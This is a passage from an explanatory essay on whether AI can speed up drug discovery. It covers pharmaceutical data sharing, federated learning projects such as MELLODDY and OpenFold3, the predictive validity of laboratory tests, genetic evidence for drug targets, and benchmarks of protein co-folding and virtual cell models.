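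Companies have occasionally pooled data directly. In the European project eTRANSAFE, they shared drug-safety information from over 10,000 studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*. Safety data are a natural place to start, since a company gains little from keeping a toxic effect secret until a competitor finds it too.

The most ambitious legal remedy is the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025. It covers the exchange of records for treatment and their "secondary use" in research and policy. A researcher or company will apply to a health data access body for a permit, then analyse the data in a secure environment from which nobody may download personal data. Patients can opt out, though their data may still be used for certain important public purposes. The regulation also addresses incompatible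 formats by requiring makers of record systems to meet common standards. The law firm Sidley expects the rules on secondary use to bring substantial changes for life-science companies (*Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation*, 2025).

Those changes are still some way off. The European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* gives these dates:

- By March 2027, the Commission must adopt several of the detailed rules needed to put the regulation into practice.
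- From March 2029, the rules on secondary use apply to most kinds of data, including electronic health records.
- From March 2031, they apply to the remaining kinds, such as genomic data.
- From March 2035, countries outside the EU can apply to join the network for secondary use.

If the powerful AI that Amodei describes arrived in 2027, about four years of his five-to-ten-year window would pass before the rules on genomic data took effect. More capable AI would not shorten that wait unless legislators changed the dates.

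### Training on data that stay where they are

Federated learning avoids some of these obstacles by sending the model to the data. In the basic version, training repeats the following round many times:

1. A central server gives every participant the same copy of the model.
2. Each participant runs the model on its own data and works out how to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors.
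3. Each participant sends back only those adjustments.
4. The server combines them, usually by averaging, and sends out the improved model.

This works because of a simple piece of mathematics. The aim is to minimise

total error = w₁ × (error on participant 1's data) + w₂ × (error on participant 2's data) + …

where w₁, w₂ and so on set how much each participant counts. The adjustment that reduces a sum is the sum of the adjustments that reduce its parts. Each participant can therefore calculate its own part at home, and the server can add the parts together without seeing any data.

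MELLODDY, the project behind the 2.6 billion data points, was the first large test of this method among competing drug companies. It ran from 2019 to 2022 with €18 million from the EU and industry, according to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022). The companies wanted to predict from a molecule's structure how it would behave in laboratory tests, such as whether it blocks a certain protein or is toxic. Because their tests differed, Oldenhof and colleagues split the model into two parts. All ten companies trained a shared "trunk" to produce a general description of molecules. Each company also had a "head", kept in-house, which used that description to predict the results of the company's own tests.

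Every company's predictions improved slightly. A chemist's blog review, *Paper comment* (2023), reports gains of over 4% in sorting compounds into classes such as active and inactive, and over 2% in predicting measured values. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* reports interim results in which the number of confident predictions rose by a median of 5.5% and a maximum of 9.7%. The blog review argues that even small gains can save work when a company screens millions of compounds. It also notes that most of the new confident predictions were for inactive compounds, which helps chemists rule molecules out more than find good ones. Predictions improved markedly more for safety tests and for how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Adding more data kept improving the predictions, but by less and less.

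The benefits were also uneven. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, says that companies that contributed a lot of data got little in return, less than companies that contributed only a little. That discourages the companies with the most to offer. Paying companies for what they contribute is hard because the encryption that hides each company's adjustments also hides how useful they were.

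The encryption is necessary because an attacker who sees a single company's adjustments can tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's data. MELLODDY therefore used secure aggregation, which lets the server add up the adjustments without seeing any individual company's. An attacker might still learn from the total that some company had tested a compound, but not which company, unless one joined or left during training and the total changed. Adding random noise would give a stronger privacy guarantee, but Oldenhof and colleagues found that it reduced the model's accuracy too much.

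A more recent project produced much larger gains. AbbVie, Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda jointly trained OpenFold3, an open-source model from Columbia University that predicts the structures of proteins and how small molecules fit into them. Apheris ran the project and tested the trained model on 1,056 of the companies' structures that were not in its training data. The table combines figures from Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* and *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*.

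| Share of test structures predicted accurately | OpenFold3 before | Average public model | OpenFold3 after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts between protein and small molecule | 35.6% | 38.4% | 52.1% |
| Position of the small molecule | 28.9% | 32.2% | 46.8% |

The jointly trained model was also 10 to 11 percentage points ahead of the best public model. It beat every version trained on one company's data alone, which is the most informative comparison because it shows that each company gained from the others' data.

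The gains were probably larger than MELLODDY's for two reasons. All five companies were predicting the shape of a protein with a molecule in it, whereas MELLODDY's companies had thousands of tests that hardly overlapped. The public data were also thin, and the private structures roughly tripled the amount relevant to drugs. The results warrant some caution because Apheris sells the technology and the test structures came from the same five companies that supplied the training data. The improved model still misplaces the small molecule in more than half of cases.

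Federated learning still requires participants to agree on data formats. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, the five companies training OpenFold3 first had to settle on a common format, quality thresholds and a way to keep test structures out of each other's training data. Each also had to approve the software under its own security rules. Training then took close to a month on 80 high-end AI chips, and whenever one company's system was slow, the other four had to wait. Getting from first training to finished model took under ten weeks, which is fast for drug development.

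The method can work for patient data too. *Federated Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) used it on two groups of volunteers that differed in size, how researchers recorded outcomes and how completely they followed people up. In both groups, the joint model was better at identifying who would develop heart disease. But the method is much easier to apply to two research cohorts than to hundreds of hospitals.

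Models trained jointly on closed data can also be closed themselves. Apheris states that a model's weights belong to the companies that trained it, although Amsen had reported that the public version of OpenFold3 would improve for everyone. Eli Lilly runs a similar scheme, TuneLab, which lets other companies use Lilly's models in exchange for training on their data. By April 2026, TuneLab had admitted about 50 of the more than 600 companies that applied.

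### Can AI clean up the mess itself?

Singhera and colleagues argue that the difficulty of combining existing data holds back cancer drug discovery, rather than the amount of data or the time needed to produce more. If so, AI ought to help a great deal. Language models can read doctors' notes, convert one coding system into another, find duplicate patient records and write the software that joins two databases. Specialists used to do much of this by hand, which made many useful combinations too expensive to attempt. Faster data cleaning also weakens one reason not to share, because scientists no longer have to spend weeks preparing a dataset for strangers.

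This argument is largely right for incompatible formats, but even then an AI can only recover information that somebody wrote down. In the cancer registries, an AI with access to the original hospital notes could tell an unexamined lymph node from a clear one. But the registry may not have those notes, and the hospital may not be allowed to release them.

AI helps much less with getting permission to use data, and may make permission harder to get. The same ability that lets AI match a patient's records across two hospitals can also let it match an anonymous record to a named person, so removing names protects people less as AI improves. A hospital or regulator could reasonably respond by tightening access. Secure environments and federated learning reduce the risk of re-identification, but someone still has to approve each use.

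Better AI could make companies either more or less secretive about their data. It makes a private archive more valuable, which is a reason to guard it but also a reason to trade access to it. The growth of the OpenFold3 group suggests that some companies now see more to gain from trading. The network has nine members, and four companies are working together on a model of how tightly molecules bind to their targets. All of this sharing is among companies that have something to offer in return, so it does little for a university group with a good idea but no archive.

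Cleaning existing data cannot recover trial results that sponsors never released or measurements that nobody took. Frank von Delft, a structural biologist at Oxford, told Amsen that there are "astonishingly little data" on how drugs interact with their targets. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, sees the lack of diversity in the data as the bottleneck, because companies have mostly studied molecules relevant to diseases they already know, while AI also needs data on unfamiliar molecules and from failed experiments. He suggests that companies might do better to produce and publish new data together than to build more complex forms of federated learning. Two recent projects, Ligand-AI and OpenBind, are doing this for proteins and small molecules, and OpenBind's team hopes that it and other facilities will eventually solve half a million structures.

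Singhera and colleagues' claim therefore fits patient records better than it fits drug chemistry. Hospitals have recorded a great deal about patients that researchers can't yet combine, but for most pairs of molecule and protein, no data exist. In MELLODDY, the largest collection of its kind, the companies had tried far less than 1% of the possible pairings of compound and test.

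## Would more data of the present kind lead to better drugs?

If the companies in MELLODDY ran every one of their compounds through every one of their tests, an AI trained on the results could predict very accurately how a new molecule would behave in any of those tests. But the tests use proteins, cells and animals, so the value of the extra data depends on how closely laboratory results correspond to results in patients.

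*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) defines a test's predictive validity as the correlation between its ranking of drug candidates and their ranking by a later, more definitive result, such as benefit in patients. At a correlation of 1 the rankings match exactly, and at 0 the test is no better than chance. Predictive validity differs from reliability, which is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated. Larger samples can make a test more reliable, but they don't help if it measures the wrong thing.

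### Picking the best of many candidates

In the simplest version of the model, a company scores N candidates in the laboratory and takes the one with the best score into trials. Suppose that scores and true benefits both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), each measured in standard deviations above the average candidate, and that the correlation between them is ρ (rho). A candidate with a score of y then has an expected benefit of ρ × y, so

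expected benefit of the pick = ρ × expected highest score among N candidates

The expected highest score is about 3.24 for 1,000 candidates and 4.39 for 100,000. The table shows the expected benefit of the pick.

| Correlation between score and benefit | Best of 1,000 candidates | Best of 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.20 |
| 0.68 | 2.20 | 2.99 |
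| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.95 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from 1,000 candidates to 100,000 improves the pick by about a third. Raising the correlation to 0.68 achieves the same with the original 1,000. Adding candidates helps so little because very high scores quickly become rare on a bell curve. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to just 0.6 helps as much as going from 1,000 candidates to about 12,000. Doubling the benefit only by adding candidates would take more than ten billion of them.

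In Scannell and Bosley's own, slightly different model, a company advances every candidate that scores above a cut-off, and the output is the share of these that turn out to be good drugs. A stricter cut-off raises that share, but the company then has to screen more candidates to find one that passes. The conclusion is much the same. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 improves the share more than screening ten times as many candidates. When the correlation is very low, even screening thousands of times as many barely helps.

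They also cite the history of the field. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers often tried new drugs directly in patients. They tested few compounds, and many of the experiments were crude by modern standards, but the results were a very good guide to what a drug would do in other patients. Doctors still discover important new uses for old drugs, although they have only about 1,000 approved molecules to observe. This history fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because regulation was also looser then and many diseases had no treatment.

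### The limit on an AI trained on laboratory tests

The same reasoning limits what an AI can learn from a laboratory test. If a test's results are its only source of information about patients, then

correlation of AI's predictions with benefit = (correlation of AI's predictions with test results) × (correlation of test results with benefit)

If a test's results have a correlation of 0.5 with benefit, and an AI's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with those results, the predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with benefit. More training data might raise the 0.8 to 0.95, and so the 0.4 to about 0.48. A perfect model of the test would reach 0.5. An AI can do better than a single noisy run of the test by averaging out random errors, but no better than a test repeated many times. The AI would still be useful because it could score millions of molecules without making them, but the table shows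 that scoring more molecules helps fairly little. In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says that data from poor biological models simply raise "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

### Where the model can mislead

The figures assume a bell curve. Scannell and Bosley often, but not always, got similar results with other distributions. If a few candidates are enormously better than the rest, a wider search is worth more than the table suggests, because the best of 100,000 may be far better than the best of 1,000.

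Other assumptions in the formula exaggerate the benefit of screening more candidates. It treats candidates as independent, but 100,000 variations on one molecule offer much less choice than 100,000 unrelated molecules. It also assumes that the correlation stays the same as the search grows, but companies often screen more candidates by switching to a cheaper, less realistic test. The correlation can also break down among the highest scores. For example, an AI that searches only for tight binding may select large, greasy molecules that bind well but that the body absorbs poorly.

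A more serious objection is that the model compares the benefits of the two improvements but not how hard each is to achieve. AI may soon make extra candidates almost free, whereas raising a correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 could take years of research with no guarantee of success. A company might sensibly add candidates first, but it would still have to pay for a trial of each one it picked, and trials account for most of the spending.

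Nobody can measure the correlation precisely either, because that would require giving patients many candidate drugs, including many that had done badly in the laboratory. Scannell and Bosley accept that estimates will be educated guesses at best. Their model is therefore good for comparing kinds of improvement but poor for forecasting how many drugs will succeed.

### Which improvements would save the most

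In 2026 *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a Perspective article in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, applied similar reasoning to AI. The group behind it, led by Andreas Bender, a specialist in computational drug discovery, modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates across all of drug development. One of the co-authors, Shaywitz (2026), writes in the commentary *AI in Drug R&D* that better success in clinical trials has the greatest effect, especially around Phase II.

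The costs and success rates from Sertkaya and colleagues imply that a company spends about $454 million in cash per approved drug, including the cost of failed drugs but not of studies after approval. The table shows how much of that a 20% improvement at a single stage would save.

| Stage | Saving if the stage costs 20% less | Saving if 20% fewer candidates fail there |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical work | $28 million | $12 million |
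| Phase I | $11 million | $23 million |
| Phase II | $20 million | $78 million |
| Phase III | $31 million | $43 million |

If a fifth fewer candidates failed in Phase II, 49% would pass instead of 36%, so the company would need about a quarter fewer candidates in Phase II and at every earlier stage. Including the return that investors could have earned elsewhere would raise the saving from cheaper preclinical work to about $70 million. But fewer Phase II failures would then save over $90 million on preclinical work alone.

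The ranking depends on what counts as a 20% improvement. If the pass rate at each stage rose by a fifth of its present value, Phase III would come first, saving $75 million compared with $49 million for Phase II, because a drug that fails in Phase III has already cost the most. By either definition, raising success rates in trials saves more than making laboratory work cheaper.

### Ligands and drugs

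Much of the work on AI nevertheless concerns an earlier step, the search for ligands, which are molecules that bind to a target. Shaywitz explains that labelled data are plentiful at this step and the problems are easier to model. The databases ChEMBL and PubChem contain more than a million known bioactive ligands, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. A drug also has to reach the right tissue at a sufficient dose, leave other proteins alone, avoid serious harm and improve the patient's condition.

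The joint training of OpenFold3 showed that more data help with ligands. A scientist interviewed in Rockefeller University's *AI could accelerate drug discovery but only if we can trust it* goes further, saying that the supply of experimental data limits AI's performance across biomedicine. On this view, AI already succeeds where basic science has produced a lot of data. That is true of protein structures, where a laboratory measurement directly answers the question, but much less true of a drug's effects in the body.

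Data on those effects are scarcer and harder to interpret. Bender and Cortes-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, counted 1,036 drugs with labels for liver damage, whereas ImageNet, the collection that helped start modern image recognition, has about 14 million images. A liver damage label is also less clear-cut than a label for whether a photograph contains a cat, because whether a compound harms the liver depends on the dose, the species, the patient's age and what else the patient takes. Even untreated laboratory animals sometimes have liver lesions. A million more measurements at one dose in one type of cell would leave most of these questions unanswered.

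Combining the existing datasets doesn't solve this either. Four commonly used ones cover how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes compounds, but they share only 0.1% of their compounds, according to *Thirty Three*, This Week in Cheminformatics' newsletter summary of the 2026 Perspective. A model that has to balance all four properties is therefore trained on an almost separate set of molecules for each.

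An AI can also learn a pattern that comes from how the compounds in its dataset were chosen. The supplement to the Perspective describes a study of which chemical features distinguish bitter compounds from others. The highest-ranked features were pieces of sugar rings. Many natural products are bitter and many carry sugars, so the pattern was real in that dataset but did not explain the taste. Most chemists would catch this mistake, but similar ones are much harder to spot when the property is toxicity or benefit.

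The group judges the evidence of clinically relevant impact from AI to be "disappointingly limited". It recommends judging an AI model by whether it improves decisions in a real project, such as which compound to advance or which programme to stop, instead of by its average accuracy on a standard dataset. Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in practice, since one may be good at finding the few compounds worth pursuing and the other at rejecting dangerous ones.

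This verdict covers only the evidence so far, and trials take so long that recent methods have barely been tested. It also isn't independent support for the 2016 argument, because Scannell is an author of both. But people with a stake in AI reach similar conclusions. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, argues that researchers don't yet understand human biology well enough for an AI to find cures in existing knowledge. She thinks AI has become good at designing drugs, but often for the wrong targets. Shaywitz cites her figures on how companies concentrate on familiar biology. In 2024, about a quarter of all drug-target pairings in development involved just 37 targets. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor who calls himself a believer in AI for biology, expects an abundance of AI-designed drugs to make the industry's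 productivity problems worse.

### Evidence from human genetics

If predictive validity matters as much as Scannell and Bosley believe, drugs chosen using better evidence about people should succeed more often. Human genetics offers a way to check this. Some people are born with a variant that weakens a particular gene, which is a little like taking a drug against that gene's protein for life. If these people get a disease less often than others, blocking the protein may prevent or treat that disease.

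*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared 29,476 pairs of drug target and disease from a commercial database of drug programmes with 81,939 known links between genes and traits. About 7% of the pairs had genetic support, meaning that the target's gene had a known link to the same disease or a very similar one. Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as pairs without it.

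Sertkaya and colleagues' figures give an overall success rate of 12.5% from Phase I. At that rate, that ratio implies that roughly 30% of supported programmes succeed, compared with 11 or 12% of the others. A company that could find enough supported targets would need to put three or four drugs into trials for each approval, instead of eight or nine. About seven in ten would still fail, because genetics can identify a good target without showing which molecule will be safe, what dose to use or whether treatment still helps once a person is ill.

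Several details suggest that the genetics reflects biology. In most disease areas, genetic support made the most difference in Phases II and III, where trials test whether a drug works, and the least in Phase I. It also mattered more when researchers could be more confident about which gene was responsible. For inherited diseases caused by a single gene, the ratio was 3.7. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* similarly found that targets were 2.84 times as likely to reach approval when a variant that probably causes disease altered the protein itself, but only 1.57 times as likely when the evidence came from molecular measurements alone, such as a variant's effect on how active a gene is.

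Failed trials provide similar evidence. In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to classify the reasons sponsors gave for stopping 28,561 trials early. Trials stopped because the drug did not seem to be working had 39% lower odds of genetic support than other trials. Trials stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic showed no such difference, as expected if genetic support reflects whether a drug works. However, trials stopped because they had recruited too few patients also had weaker support, which the researchers had not expected. They suspect that some sponsors had quietly lost confidence in the drug.

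The main weakness of this evidence is that it is retrospective. In most of Minikel and colleagues' cases, researchers discovered the genetic link only after the drug programme had begun. Extra effort by companies on supported drugs is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the evidence doesn't show what happens when companies choose targets because of their genetics. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* raises this objection to earlier studies of the same kind. King, Davis and Degner (2019) partly answer it in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* They tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene diseases.

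Most links between genes and diseases don't lead to drugs either. Large studies of type 2 diabetes raised the number of associated genes from 217 to 862. Only one of the first 217 was the target of a marketed drug and had no single-gene evidence. Two of the 645 new genes were targets of marketed drugs, compared with four of the 19 genes known to cause inherited forms of the disease.

More genetic data of the present kind would probably still help. Minikel and colleagues found that genetic discoveries predicted success about equally well whether they were recent or old, and whether the variants had small or large effects. They estimate that companies have taken only 1.1% of genetically supported gene-disease pairs into trials. But when genetics did motivate a programme, the first trial came on average 13 years after the discovery, and approval came after 21 years.

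### Could AI find better tests?

Believers in AI can accept all this and reply that AI may raise predictive validity itself. It could find a combination of weak signals that predicts benefit much better than any one of them, or design laboratory models that behave more like a patient's tissue. Virtual cells, which are computer models of whole cells, are one attempt at this.

The mathematics of combining signals is encouraging up to a point. If k tests each have a correlation of ρ with benefit and of c with one another, their average has a correlation with benefit of

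ρ × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c))

Suppose ten weak tests each have a correlation of 0.3 with benefit. If the tests are related only because each partly reflects the true benefit, the correlation between any two of them, c, is 0.09, and their average has a correlation of about 0.7 with benefit. But if they share other errors, perhaps because they all use similar cells, c might be 0.5. The average of ten tests then reaches only 0.40, and the average of a thousand reaches 0.42. Adding genetics, human tissue and patient records to cell tests should therefore help much more than adding further cell tests. Scannell and Bosley likewise found that a second test can even make decisions worse if it closely resembles the first but poorly predicts benefit in patients.

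To learn which signals are reliable, an AI also needs examples of drugs whose results in patients are known. There are only a few thousand, and sponsors often don't share the detailed results of failures. Scannell and Bosley recommend assembling a standard set of drugs with known effects for each disease, so that researchers can check their laboratory models against it. But companies have little reason to pay for this. Shaywitz points out that a company can profit from a molecule it owns, while a better test may also help its competitors. He sees a role for disease foundations, public funders and groups of companies that share the cost.

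An AI may be able to predict which drugs will work without understanding the disease. Shaywitz notes that a pattern in data could be useful even when nobody can explain it, as long as it reliably predicts what happens in patients. Koller doesn't think researchers need a complete model of human biology either, and proposes measuring how human cells and tissues respond to changes relevant to one disease at a time.

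A convincing test would be for an AI to predict the outcomes of Phase II trials before anyone knows the results. Some of the drugs should have new targets, since it is much easier to predict that another drug against a proven target will work. The AI should also beat predictions based on genetic support alone. If drugs that the AI rated highly passed Phase II 50% of the time and the others 36%, researchers would need about 190 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They could use trials that companies are already running, but Phase II takes almost three years on average.

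Testing an AI on past trials would be faster, but the results would be harder to interpret because the medical literature it was trained on may report which drugs succeeded. To avoid this, researchers would have to test a model trained only on material from before the trials ended, or use trials whose results never became public.

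## Can computer models of proteins, cells and patients replace experiments?

An AI that could predict how a drug affects patients would make missing data and slow trials matter much less. Prediction has already replaced much of the laboratory work of determining the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. The company has since published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

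### Why protein structure suited AI

AlphaFold had unusually good training data. Biologists have deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank since 1971, and journals later began requiring them to do so. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures in a common format. At the usual estimate of $100,000 per structure, these had cost laboratories about $17 billion.

The problem also had a well-defined answer. A protein's sequence of amino acids largely determines its shape, and the shape is a list of atom positions that researchers can compare with measurements. Comparing related proteins from many species also helps show which parts lie close together, because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a change in the other.

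The field also had a reliable test. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, entrants predict the structures of proteins from their sequences. Laboratories have worked out these structures but not yet published them, so entrants cannot adjust their models to fit the answers.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape directly from its sequence instead of simulating the physical process of folding. This takes far less computing, but it required training on the results of completed experiments.

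### Molecules unlike the training data

To design a drug, chemists also need to know where a small molecule sits in a protein and how tightly it binds. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, and similar models such as OpenFold3 predict the protein's shape and the molecule's position together, which researchers call co-folding. Their accuracy depends strongly on how closely a new case resembles the training data, according to *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026). That study compared seven models and found that when a model's repeated predictions for the same protein and molecule disagree, they are more likely to be wrong. Chemists can use this disagreement to decide which predictions to check in the laboratory.

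Predicting how tightly a molecule binds is harder. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested co-folding models on randomly chosen proteins, many of which had relatives in the training data. The models' predictions had a correlation of 0.588 with measured binding strength, but predicting the average for each protein family reached 0.564, and a basic statistical model given no information about the molecule reached about 0.64. When the test contained only new protein families, the statistical model's correlation fell to between 0.25 and 0.33. On the most unfamiliar families, a simple model still beat the co-folding models. Much of the co-folding models' apparent skill on the randomly chosen proteins therefore came from recognising the family.

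*Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) similarly suggests that recent gains in scoring protein binding may partly reflect better memorisation. It also found that a small amount of data on a new protein narrows the gap between a model's performance on that protein and on familiar ones, so a few well-chosen experiments can make the model much more useful for a new target.

Co-folding models do learn something that carries over to new proteins. In *zPocket*, Portnoi, Keys and colleagues (2026) used these models' internal features to find binding sites, the pockets where a drug could attach. Existing tests overlapped with the models' training data, so the team built a new one from unseen pockets. They concluded that the approach could greatly improve the search for binding sites. A chemist could use such a model to decide where on a protein to look, even if its estimates of binding strength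 are poor.

Proteins also change shape, and many drugs work by holding a protein in one shape. A study cited in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) reports a persistent bias in predictions for proteins with several shapes. Another found that a model can place the molecule correctly and still get the protein's shape wrong.

### How a virtual cell works

Virtual cells are meant to predict something that binding alone cannot show, which is how a whole cell responds when a drug or a genetic change alters one of its parts. Most of them learn from perturbation data, in the following way:

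1. Researchers turn down a different gene in each of many cells, usually with a form of CRISPR called CRISPRi, or add drugs to the cells.
2. They measure how active every gene is in each treated cell and in untreated control cells.
3. The model receives the control cells and the name of the gene or drug, and predicts the activity of every gene after the change. Training reduces the difference between its predictions and the measurements.
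4. Researchers test the model on genes, drugs or types of cell that they left out of the training.

How well a cell model scores depends heavily on what was left out of its training data. *VCBench* (2026) tests these models on genes, drugs, cell lines, donors and entire studies that were absent from their training data. Predicting a new gene's effect in a familiar cell line is much easier than predicting any effect in a new type of cell.

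A common measure of error is the distance between the prediction and the measurement:

error = √(sum over all genes of (predicted activity − measured activity)²)

A model's prediction error means little by itself because altering one gene often leaves the activity of most others almost unchanged. A model that always predicts no change can therefore have a small error, so researchers compare models with simple baselines like that one.

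### Deep learning against simple baselines

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models with such baselines. One test used leukaemia cells in which researchers had made 100 genes more active, singly and in 124 pairs. The team trained the models on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other half. The baseline simply added the separate effects:

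activity with A and B changed = activity with A changed + activity with B changed − activity in control cells

All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum, which used no data on pairs. They also did no better than a baseline that always predicted no change at identifying pairs whose combined effect differed from the sum. For single genes missing from the training data, none of the deep models consistently beat a linear model or the average response to all the other changes.

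A linear model trained on perturbation data from another cell line beat everything else, while training on millions of undisturbed cells added little. The team asked the deep models' developers to check its code, so careless use is unlikely to explain those models' poor results. But the team used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. In the Pfizer study *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep models.

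Several groups replied that the metrics were at fault. Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, argue that the metrics largely explain the negative results. Most genes barely respond to a perturbation, so correctly predicting the few that do lowers a model's average error only slightly. *Diversity by Design* (2025) shows that this also distorts training, since a model can reduce its error by predicting nearly the same response for every perturbation. It recommends giving more weight to the genes that change and scoring models on a scale from an uninformative baseline to a good experimental comparison.

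Better metrics can also make deep models look worse. If all treated cells respond to the handling in the same way, a model that predicts only this shared response will correlate well with the measurements, even though it predicts nothing specific to individual genes. *Systema* (Viñas Torné and colleagues) found across ten datasets that simple averages performed about as well as established models. It proposes scoring how well a model distinguishes one change from another. A recent review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, considers the matter unsettled and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use.

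The amount of data seems to matter at least as much as the metric. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested more than 600 models for the company GenBio AI. Like Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, they saw little benefit from complex models on the pairs dataset. But some models did much better than others on a larger dataset, with about 2,000 altered genes in each of four cell lines. In one cell line, the best model closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the limit set by experimental error. It predicted the effects of altering a gene from the measured effects of genes with similar known interactions, and most of the knowledge about those interactions came from earlier experiments. For drugs, no model convincingly beat the baselines at predicting how much each gene changed, though some were better at predicting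 which genes changed.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, has tried to create a version of CASP for the field. In 2025 it released State, a model trained on 167 million undisturbed cells and more than 100 million treated ones, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026). State predicts the effects of known changes in new cell types well, but Cole and colleagues found that a much simpler neural network matched or beat it in three of six comparisons.

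Arc Institute's first Virtual Cell Challenge, also in 2025, asked teams to predict the effects of turning down genes in human stem cells. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. Almost all the models did worse than a simple average on one of the three measures, and teams could raise their scores on another by exaggerating the predicted changes. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* says that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines, although they had become much better at telling changes apart. The winners combined deep learning with ordinary statistics.

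The 2026 challenge was harder and more useful because teams had to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes in cell lines for which they had data only on undisturbed cells. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that many cells that matter in medicine are rare, do not grow outside the body or change when they do, so researchers cannot easily experiment on them. On the challenge's scale, predicting the average response scores 0 and repeating the real experiment scores 1.

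| Entry | Final score | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina | 0.440 | Its own large collection and other data |
| FlowState (two independent researchers) | 0.335 | 222 public datasets |
| Xaira Therapeutics | 0.326 | Its own and public data |
| VenusCell (mostly the work of AI agents) | 0.220 | Public data |

The top three scores come from DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report. The leading teams took real results for the same genes in other cells and adjusted them to the new ones, rather than generating answers from a general model of the cell. They could do this because at least 277 of the 300 genes already appeared in public experiments on other cell lines. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, credited its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of perturbation data. FlowState's second place shows that a small team can do well with public data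 if it cleans them carefully.

Arc's analysis of the ten best models in the preliminary round found that all of them predicted responses that were too similar across cell lines. When researchers turned down the same gene in different cell lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the models predicted responses with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89. The models had learned what cells have in common but missed much of what makes each one different. Drug developers often need to know those differences, because a drug should harm tumour cells and spare healthy ones. Some leading models also predicted far too many changes. Illumina's typically predicted about 500 affected genes, whereas the experiments found a few dozen.

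VenusCell is a test of what AI agents can do with scarce data. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on the challenge for 34 days, with short instructions from people who had little experience in the field. The agents ran 4,550 computational experiments for about $7,700. Their preliminary-round score rose from 0.104 to 0.234, and more than half of the gain after their first baseline came by day 9. New public datasets and better ways of checking predictions helped, but larger neural networks did not, and switching between language models made no clear difference. The team estimates that doubling the spending would raise the score to about 0.27. One campaign cannot show what a much more capable AI would achieve, but FlowState's score of 0.335 shows that better analysis of the public data could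 have taken the agents further.

Google DeepMind's CellGemma, from December 2026, is the strongest recent evidence for large models. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained it on 564 million cells to predict how each response differs from the average. Across 32 tests, it recovered 49% of the recoverable biological signal, compared with 33% when an average response was used as the prediction and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. It was less accurate in unfamiliar settings. On data from patients' tumours, the correlation between its predictions and the measurements was 0.53 when the test data came from a study included in its training, and 0.28 when they came from another study.

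### Hearts, drug levels and simulated patients

Some of the most widely used models in medicine contain little or no AI. Researchers write equations for processes they already understand, measure the quantities in those equations and use a computer to calculate the results.

Drug-distribution models treat the body as a set of organs joined by blood vessels. For an organ that neither breaks down nor excretes the drug, the basic equation is

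V × (rate of change of C) = Q × (C_blood − C ÷ K)

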